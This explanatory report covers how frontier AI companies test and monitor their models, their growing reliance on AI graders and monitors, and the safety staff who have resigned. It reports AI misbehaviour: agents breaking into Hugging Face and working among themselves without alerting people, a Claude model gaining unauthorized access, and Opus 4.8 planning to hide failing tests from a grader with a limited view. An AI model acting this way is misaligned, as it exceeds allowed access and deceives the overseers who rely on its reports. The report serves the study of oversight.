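# Resignations over AI dependence in safety work, and internal escalation at frontier AI companies

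## Safety work at AI companies and the ways staff can object

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a company releases a new model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior, build protections around it, watch how it acts inside the company and write up the risk. AI models now do a growing part of this work, including running tests, grading the results, monitoring other models and helping with the reports. During the same period, some employees have resigned over how these companies handle safety.

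A safety-critical process is work whose failure could let a company train, use or release a dangerous model without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed such a failure in August 2026. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the filters that should have blocked exchanges about biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where a pool of about 50,000 contractors rated the models' answers. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of their alerts, so nobody noticed.

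AI dependence means that people could not carry out a safety-critical process, or could not check its result, without AI models. A team that has a model sort its test results, but could still sort them by hand in a week, uses AI without depending on it. Safety staff, the employees whose job is to assess, reduce or report the risks of the company's models, deal with this question most directly. Other researchers also raise safety concerns, but the company did not hire them to do so.

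### The work on one model, from first tests to release

A company's safety framework sets out what it will test and which protections each result requires. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists recurring features, including a testing schedule, conditions for halting development and accountability arrangements. Frameworks change often. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

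Safety work begins with capability tests, which measure what a model could do in the wrong hands or on its own, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The company's specialists run most of these tests, and outside groups run some. The company's response depends on whether a result crosses a threshold it wrote down beforehand. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold can't be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

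An alignment assessment tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, including when it seems to be unobserved. Testers place the model in staged situations and keep transcripts, the written record of its instructions, reasoning and actions. They also draw on ordinary use. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed reports from staff who had tried the model, automated monitoring of its logs and a review of its training data. (A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, giving its test results and known risks.)

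The timing of this assessment matters because companies use a model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let Mythos Preview work widely inside the company as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behavior appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use. One day was too short to reproduce the long, networked tasks that concerned the company most.

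Safeguards are protections around the model, including limits on who gets access, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), and classifiers, which are AI systems that scan exchanges for dangerous content and can block them. Red teams, which are people or programs that play the attacker, then try to get past the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI staff describe the safeguards in a written report, and a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads it together with the report on the model's capabilities. The group judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation.

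Monitoring of internal use grew quickly after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system OpenAI built up afterwards. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which review the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. When the safety, security and research teams receive a serious alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

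Automated monitoring is useful because it is fast. In a September incident at OpenAI, a model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended automated review of logs to most internal use of its frontier agents. Anthropic had reason to do so, because in one evaluation the AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and the company noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

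A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Unlike a system card, which covers one release, the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's activities as a whole, including its safeguards and the models that only employees can use. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company issues a new report every three to six months, and a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. In-house experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and make the final decision about how it affects development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the board, receive the report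 after approval. They must approve it themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

Outsiders can comment on a company's safety work, within limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the report's August edition for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. The reviewers kept their conclusions.

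The last step is the decision whether to release a model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases and can delay one until its concerns are resolved, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would update its framework, so these details may change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and they can decide against a release. On November 30, 2026, for example, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

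At both companies, safety staff produce the evidence and executives decide what to do with it, so an employee who thinks the evidence has become unreliable has to persuade someone else to act.

### Why companies give parts of this work to AI

The plainest reason for using AI in safety work is volume. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through almost 133 million exchanges to find out what had passed through during the eleven months without filters. At one minute per exchange, one person would have needed more than a thousand working years to read them. The model flagged 1,197 exchanges. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-team exercises. People read the 62, plus a sample of 30 red-team transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the model's first pass, since no person read the other exchanges.

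Models also come out in quick succession. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had days to study a model, down from weeks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI planned for this in 2025 with automated tests that could keep pace with frequent updates, backed by in-depth reviews.

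There is also a shortage of people who can do the work. Judging whether an answer would help someone build a biological weapon takes a biologist, and finding new ways past a safeguard takes a skilled attacker. Anthropic used to rely on a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding ways past its safeguards, with hundreds of participants. It then set a goal of developing an internal method that would match or beat the participants' combined results against its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that an automated system met this goal in October 2026.

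These reasons are serious, and an automated check that reads everything may well catch more than a human check that reads a small fraction, but the checker may share the faults of what it checks. Anthropic anticipates a stage at which AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments and are also good at deception. Analysts would then have to consider the possibility that AI had manipulated much of the key evidence. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already includes a review by Claude of the section on misalignment. Anthropic gave the model access to internal chat channels, documents and code for the review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The review supplemented human judgment, which is different from a process in which the AI's verdict replaces the human one.

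### An engineer with a concern

In a hypothetical example of AI replacing some human review, an engineer at a frontier AI company finds that two models grade the transcripts from its alignment tests, and that both belong to the same family as the model being tested. The share of transcripts that people also read has fallen from 20% to 5%. Nothing has visibly gone wrong, but the engineer does not know whether the graders are missing anything.

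Of every 1,000 transcripts, 950 now have no human reader, against 800 before. This may be harmless. Perhaps the 5% are the hard cases and the old 20% were a random sample. It may also mean that a fault common to the whole family would pass the test, the graders and the release decision in turn. The engineer can take the matter to several places, roughly in order of distance from the desk:

1. The manager, who may know the explanation and can often restore the old practice within days.
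2. A named officer or a hotline. At Anthropic, staff can report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the officer in charge of it or to an executive outside that officer's reporting line, and Anthropic (2026) has added a path for informal questions. A drop from 20% to 5% may breach no rule at all, which makes the informal path useful.
3. The board or one of its committees, which can overrule executives but depends on others for its knowledge of the tests.
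4. A regulator. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Where a company has described its safety process to satisfy a law, a gap between description and practice may become a legal matter.
5. An outside evaluator or the press. An evaluator has the skill to test the concern but often needs the company's permission to see anything. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". A journalist needs no such permission and can do little to check a claim about graders without documents or a second source.
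6. Resignation, quiet or public.

Internal escalation means taking a concern up through the company, from a manager to an officer, a committee or the board. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a channel outside the normal chain of management, which can be an internal one such as the company's own hotline. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Whether a report is protected depends on what it says, who receives it and where it is made. An alarming subject alone does not make it protected.

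Staff don't have to escalate an objection one step at a time, and sometimes they don't have time to. If testers have only days with a model before its release, a month-long inquiry will end after the model is out.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes what people do when a firm, organization or state they rely on gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to repair it from within by complaining, arguing or proposing a change, which he called voice. Every rung of the ladder below resignation is a form of voice. Resignation is exit, and resigning with a public letter combines exit and voice.

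Hirschman also made the less obvious point that easy exit can weaken voice. One of the book's starting points was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly even though trucks competed with it. The shippers who minded most moved their goods to the trucks, so the railway lost the customers most likely to complain. Because public money covered its losses, their departure did not force it to improve.

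A sought-after safety researcher is somewhat like those shippers. Someone who could start at another company next month has less reason to spend half a year arguing about grading methods, and the people who care most about the methods may be the first to leave. If the engineer in the invented case leaves quietly, the company may lose the one person who had noticed the fall from 20% to 5%. But the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to an employee who might leave and would be hard to replace. Loyalty, the third word of Hirschman's title, keeps people at the company long enough to try. Whether the option to leave weakens or strengthens voice depends on how much the company needs the person and on whether anyone who stays takes up the argument.

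Resignations over AI safety are well documented. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, for instance, mentions the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in early 2026 over concerns about the dangers of AI. But a person can fear where the technology is heading, or object to a loosened safety framework, without having any view on whether humans or AI should grade transcripts in safety work. Establishing whether AI dependence played a part in each departure requires examining what that person said and did.

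## Reasons safety staff have given for resigning

No employee of a frontier AI company appears to have publicly given AI dependence in safety work as the main reason for resigning. Those who explained their departures wrote about a race between companies, a careless culture, loosened commitments and the lack of any reliable way to align very capable models. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, came closest to the subject when he criticized an automatic shutdown that had failed.

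Not all of these people were safety staff. Robinson was, as were Mrinank Sharma and Joe Benton, who both left Anthropic. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Shaya Zarkesh worked on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and then led a team that built research infrastructure. Their jobs affect what they could have seen. A pretraining researcher, for example, knows how fast models are improving but may not know who grades the transcripts of an alignment test.

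### Products, values and pressure

Safety leaders had been leaving OpenAI for two years before the departures of 2026. Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products for years (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He and Ilya Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Journalists later reported that the team never got the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. Leike objected to the company's priorities, not to AI doing safety work in principle. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 with a plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person.

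Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, led a team that worked on policies to help both the company and society, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). Steven Adler, whose departure became public in January 2025, thought AI labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity, Fortune (2025) reported. The Superalignment team dissolved when Leike left, and the Mission Alignment team, which seems to have succeeded it, disbanded in February 2026, according to Gizmodo. Such turnover may make a slow change in testing harder to notice, because fewer people remember how the company used to test.

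Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 9, 2026. He studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and helped deploy defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He also wrote one of the first AI safety cases, or structured arguments that a system is safe enough. He reprinted his farewell letter on Substack in *Why I Left Anthropic*.

In the letter, Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, at Anthropic and in society, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He also praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions. He mentioned no particular incident and did not complain about AI models doing safety work.

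A footnote suggests that Sharma had more specific views than the letter shows. He had written two internal documents, one on planning for high-risk situations and one on strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through internal transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented it, so outsiders can't tell whether the documents discuss how Anthropic tests its models.

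Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leaders, came closest to replying for the company. He told The Telegraph that Sharma's work had been critical to improving safety at Anthropic and other labs, according to Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry*. This praise doesn't address Sharma's point about pressure.

In the same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* recounts her worry that a service built to hold people's attention would make them dependent on AI for support in their lives. Sharma's last project at Anthropic had a similar subject, how AI assistants could distort people's humanity. Both were concerned with the people who use AI products rather than safety work's reliance on AI, so a search for resignations over "AI dependence" can easily turn up their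 cases by mistake.

### The race between companies

Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), he announced his decision on September 9, and his reason was concern that AI could cause human extinction.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway, because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would, so it was important to get there first.

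The danger Coxon had in mind depends on recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build better AI. Pfeiffer and Huo (2026) explain in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* that if AI takes over most of the research, progress could become so fast that safety work falls behind. People could then lose the ability to make sure that the systems share human goals. The companies haven't fully automated their research, but they are moving in that direction.

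Neither company answered NPR's requests for comment on the resignation. The Associated Press got no immediate reply either. Its report, published in The Times of Israel as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), mentions a recent statement by Anthropic that it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Executives at both companies have also argued that safety and capability don't have to conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan points out that the consequences can be worse when those models do go wrong.

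Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers publicly answered Coxon and largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that researchers only had methods that could nudge AI systems toward better behavior.

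Hubinger and Marks run parts of Anthropic's safety work, so their agreement carries weight on a subject Coxon had not worked on himself. They also still worked there, so nobody can attribute their views to a grievance against a former employer. They confirmed the size of the danger and the lack of a solution, but neither they nor Coxon claimed that Anthropic's tests were unsound.

People who left in the autumn of 2026 could point to real incidents. More than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents went out of control over several months, according to Pfeiffer and Huo. One group broke into Hugging Face, and another compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI called the Hugging Face episode the most severe activity of its kind that it had found in its models. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an outside company's system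 during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then extended its review to about 481 million transcripts, according to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026).

These incidents bear on AI dependence in two ways that the people who resigned did not spell out. First, an agent that sees other agents misbehaving should alert a person, but the agents at Hugging Face seemed more inclined to work among themselves. This matters for any company that relies on some of its models to report on others. Second, Anthropic's review covered 481 million transcripts, more than any human team could read, so investigating a failure of control can increase a company's reliance on AI.

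Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before explaining why on September 11, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He was going to the outside evaluator METR and had planned to write about the move later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to do it sooner.

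Benton's departure was less of a protest than its timing suggests. He wrote that the problem was "not about one particular company", and he thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He mainly called for outside scrutiny. He argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, so companies should report incidents and near-misses, write safety frameworks that meet minimum standards, and let independent assessors check their compliance. Independent assessment would also help with AI dependence, since an assessor could ask who grades the tests, although Benton did not make that argument.

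Zarkesh also focused on the race, but blamed Anthropic more directly. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, left around the end of August 2026 and published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), on November 26. The letter starts from Anthropic's good intentions. It argues that employees who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify giving up a safety principle that would slow it down. Zarkesh came to doubt that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

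The letter gives two examples of loosened commitments, both of which Zarkesh attributed to competitive pressure. Anthropic removed its promise to unilaterally pause capabilities progress under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to end "zero data retention", under which it does not store a business customer's exchanges. This arrangement affects safety because neither people nor models can review exchanges that the company never stored.

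Zarkesh also gave Anthropic considerable credit. The company had brought in external evaluators, delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. These sacrifices make it hard to argue that Anthropic always puts its position first. Zarkesh would reply that the overall effect still counts, because Anthropic had sped up the race and its distrust of competitors and of China had made cooperation harder.

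The reasons given in letters like this one may also have taken shape partly after the resignation. Zarkesh wrote the letter after three months of talking with hundreds of people outside Anthropic, and said that some of the doubts behind the decision had since grown stronger. Zarkesh had not fully recognized the extent of this motivated reasoning while working there. The letter may therefore be a better guide to Anthropic's effect on the world than to Zarkesh's thinking on the last day at work.

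### Robinson and OpenAI's safety culture

Robinson, who has publicly criticized OpenAI's safety process, knew it unusually well. He worked at the company for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. thezvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson was also the lead writer of the system card for Astra, the model that OpenAI placed at its Critical threshold. He announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, 2026.

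Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He thought this had become too risky because models had grown far more capable and dangerous within six months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that his colleagues were smart and hardworking but that the company was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next.

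Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which plan slowly and have several layers of protection so that one person's mistake doesn't lead to a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also argued that, before building much more capable systems, companies need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. In an interview on The Ezra Klein Show, he called alignment a problem of science rather than engineering, because the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, not of effort or money.

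An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which supports its claim about holding models back.

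The promise of better monitoring is a less complete answer. OpenAI's monitoring already relies on classifiers and AI investigators to decide what people should look at, so improving it may mean giving AI more of the work. That could well catch trouble sooner, but the improvements would give the company the independent layers of protection Robinson was asking for only if they could work when the AI monitors failed.

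Others disagreed about how much of iterative deployment was wrong. Brundage thought the idea had given companies license to be sloppy and regretted helping to spread it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a great success, and that if further scaling turned out to be too dangerous, people would have learned this from deployment. Brundage then narrowed the objection, saying that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but that releasing a model with known flaws only gets products out faster and doesn't speed up learning. thezvi agreed with Robinson about the culture but thought his remedy of using methods from aviation and nuclear power would not be enough for superintelligence.

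Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, left the company in July, and reports did not describe the departure as a protest. In October, Achiam called Robinson's criticism substantial and correct. Achiam thought that safety practices that had worked for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. These later comments do not establish why Achiam left.

### How close the reasons come to AI dependence

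Most of the people above gave more than one reason. The table sorts the reasons by subject and leaves out Brundage and Achiam, whose later comments are not evidence of why they left.

| Reason | Who gave it | What they objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Adler, Coxon, Benton, Zarkesh | Competition makes companies take risks that they would otherwise avoid |
| Culture | Leike, Sharma, Coxon, Robinson | Products or speed come before safety, or staff don't take the danger seriously enough |
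| Broken or loosened commitments | Zarkesh | Anthropic gave up a promise to pause and reversed a decision on data retention |
| Unsolved alignment | Robinson, Benton | Nobody knows how to ensure that much more capable models will behave safely |
| Too little outside scrutiny | Benton | The public can't see what happens inside the companies |
| Reliance on automated or AI-run safeguards | Nobody as a main reason; Robinson in part | An automatic shutdown failed, and the company had too few layers of protection |

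The shutdown that Robinson cited was meant to stop an agent automatically. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes it as a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent. Monitoring had already alerted staff to the problem.

This was a failure of automation, a broader category than AI dependence. A kill switch can be ordinary software that cuts off an agent's access when it receives a signal, without a model making any judgment. The failure was also visible because the agent kept running, whereas when a model grading an alignment test misses something, the result looks like a pass. Robinson's case therefore supports a demand for backups in general, but gives little direct evidence about whether companies trust AI judgment too much.

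Robinson's demand for several layers of protection does apply to AI graders, though. In the invented case of the engineer, if the two graders share a blind spot with the model under test, the second adds much less protection than an independent check would. The reduction in human reading also removes some of the protection that did not depend on the same family of models. An engineer could cite Robinson in support of layered protection, but not as someone who left over the same problem.

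Coxon's job had been to make models more capable. He feared that competition would lead companies to skip oversight steps, but said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

A company that is short of time can drop a test, or keep it and let a model grade it. If it drops the test, somebody may notice the gap in the system card, whereas a model-graded test still appears there with a result, and a reader may not be able to tell how many transcripts a person read. Racing could plausibly lead to AI dependence in this way, but Coxon did not say that it had.

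The argument that alignment is unsolved may be the most useful one for someone worried about AI graders, even though it was about something larger. If Marks is right that researchers can only nudge models toward better behavior, a company would have to check that its grader is reliable rather than assume that good training made it so. Hubinger's statement about superintelligence applies less to graders, since a grader doesn't have to be superintelligent and a company can test it on transcripts that people have already judged.

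While discussing how companies might agree to slow down, Zarkesh thought shared tests of alignment and capability might be too hard to carry out because the ways models fail are becoming harder to measure. This problem would apply whether people or models graded the tests. If Zarkesh is right, returning the human share to 20% would help only to the extent that people can still recognize a failure when they read one.

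### Who writes a public letter

A handful of public letters can't show why people in general leave AI companies, because the writers are self-selected. Someone who quits over a dispute with a manager or for a better job rarely publishes an essay about it, and someone with a dramatic warning is more likely to find readers. Zarkesh noted that few people leave Anthropic, which makes each letter from there more noticeable and the sample even smaller.

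Some readers also doubt the writers' motives. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from a Chinese news site, collected reactions to Robinson's essay. One commenter wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Another thought that people speak freely once they have earned enough. A writer's wealth has no bearing on whether a shutdown failed. The suspicion also doesn't fit Coxon well, since he left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

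Some current employees share views expressed in the departing employees' letters. Nolan reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools that could deliberately slow the automated development of AI. Together with the statements from Hubinger and Marks, this makes it unlikely that only a few unhappy former employees fear racing. It is unclear from this evidence how many of the signers would consider resigning, or whether any of them worry about AI graders.

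Public resignation letters probably underreport concerns about AI dependence in particular, because they have to make sense to people who have never heard of an alignment assessment. Robinson's essay ran to about 1,270 words, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, and had to cover his job, the incidents, the culture and his remedies. Extinction or a failed kill switch is easy to grasp, but a change in the share of transcripts that people read takes several paragraphs to explain. Most readers would not know whether 5% is low.

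Confidentiality makes this worse. Sharma could say publicly that people at Anthropic faced pressure, but could not publish the documents where he had given details. The engineer in the invented case would have the same problem, because the grading method and the two percentages are internal. Without them, the engineer might write only that the company was cutting corners on safety, and a reader sorting resignation letters by subject would put this one under culture.

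## Finding where a safety process depends on AI

Someone who wants to map AI dependence can avoid the problem of confidentiality at first by starting with documents the company has already published. System cards are the best place to start. The reader can take one result, such as a low score for deception, and trace whether a person, a model or ordinary software did each step behind it: writing the test, playing the other side of the conversation, giving the score, checking it, and deciding what it meant.

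Ordinary software needs its own category because some automated checks don't use AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Professional red-teamers devised the attacks, and a program in the test environment checked whether each one had worked. An engineer can read that program to confirm its result, which nobody can do with a model that has scored a long conversation 3 out of 10 for deception.

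### Test code

In the clearest documented case, before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic's staff used the model through the programming tool Claude Code to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyze the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and named the risk that a misaligned model could influence the system that measures it.

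Evaluation infrastructure gives the model its tasks, records what it does and calculates the score. A bad repair to this infrastructure, accidental or deliberate, might discard failed runs as technical errors or end a task before the bad behavior appears, and the published score would still look normal.

Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6. It considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no sign of such goals in this one. The argument is partly circular because some of the evidence came from infrastructure the model had helped to repair, but Anthropic also drew on outside testers and pilot use of the model.

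Anthropic also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. An engineer who asks a model for a repair and then reads it line by line is using AI, but if nobody on the team can follow the repair, the team depends on AI. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford listed the debugging among his main concerns about the release and objected more broadly that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did so much of the evaluating.

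People still did important parts of this assessment, including criticizing the report on the model's capabilities and making the final decision. Anthropic had even gone back to relying more on people for one question, whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model had roughly reached the limits of the automated tests for this, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. Companies may need more human judgment when models reach the limits of their tests.

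### How an automated audit works

Anthropic has other models conduct most of the conversations it uses to test how a model behaves. In its automated behavioral audit, an investigator model creates a situation for the target, which is the model under test, and a judge model scores what happened. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released for others to use, has the same three roles. Anthropic used Petri to compare Opus 4.8 with models from outside the company.

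The audit of Opus 4.8 went as follows:

1. People wrote most of a list of about 1,300 scenario descriptions. These covered attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave and routine work.
2. The investigator took a description and built the situation. It could write the target's instructions, play the user, and invent tools and the results they returned. In some sessions it gave the target real tools on an isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code.
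3. The target responded and the investigator pressed on. The investigator could rewind or restart, so one session might contain dozens of separate conversations.
4. The judge scored the target's behavior on several dozen dimensions, including deceiving the user and taking reckless actions.
5. Anthropic averaged the scores over about 2,600 sessions and compared them with the scores of earlier models.

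There were about twice as many sessions as scenarios because two investigators each worked through the list. One was Claude Mythos Preview and the other was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The same two models also scored the sessions, so Claude models filled all three roles. The investigators mostly agreed, and swapping one for the other would not have reversed any significant result. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of one investigator produced the findings, but doesn't rule out a weakness that all Claude models share.

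People write the scenarios at the beginning and read some of the transcripts at the end. A Petri user typically starts with the transcripts that the judge scored as most worrying. This saves a lot of time, but a person may never open a transcript that the judge wrongly scored as harmless.

For the whole alignment assessment of Opus 4.8, experts spent more than a hundred hours and read "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts. The targeted tests alone had generated tens or hundreds of thousands. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, gives slightly narrower figures of hundreds of transcripts read by experts and tens of thousands generated by the tests. On those figures, the number of transcripts people read could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 10% of the number the tests generated. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Anthropic reads more or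 less than the 5% in the engineer's invented case, though an employee could probably find out.

Using a model to play the user also limits what a test can establish. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to judge how likely various transcripts were to come from a test. The model had more trouble when the audit used a real coding environment, but it easily told fully simulated sessions from 89 real ones. Anthropic found this concerning because simulated sessions are its best tool for predicting behavior in many high-stakes situations. In the September assessment, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough on a test of running influence campaigns to suggest a dangerous ability to manipulate people. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. That test therefore depends on AI even if people read every transcript, and a firmer answer would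 require human participants.

### Monitoring, summaries and drafts

Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal use also covers evaluation transcripts. It found Opus 4.8 trying to get around a block on certain websites in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. People could not have found events that rare by reading a small sample.

The monitoring also revealed a model trying to fool a grader. Opus 4.8 was working on a coding task, and a second model, the grader, was supposed to stop it from finishing while tests were still failing. The grader saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the grader's messages and concluded that the grader was wrong. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view.

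This was a grader for everyday work, not for an alignment test, and Anthropic described such cases as very rare. Still, the case is a reason to ask what material a grader is given as well as which model it is. If a system card mentioned only "automated grading", readers couldn't tell whether the grader read the whole transcript or only the end.

People may rely on AI most heavily for summarizing. To review how Opus 4.8 had behaved in training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts. Tools running on Opus 4.7 summarized pieces of each transcript, then condensed those summaries. The tools also rated each summary for surprising or worrying behavior. Several researchers read summaries and the transcripts behind some of them.

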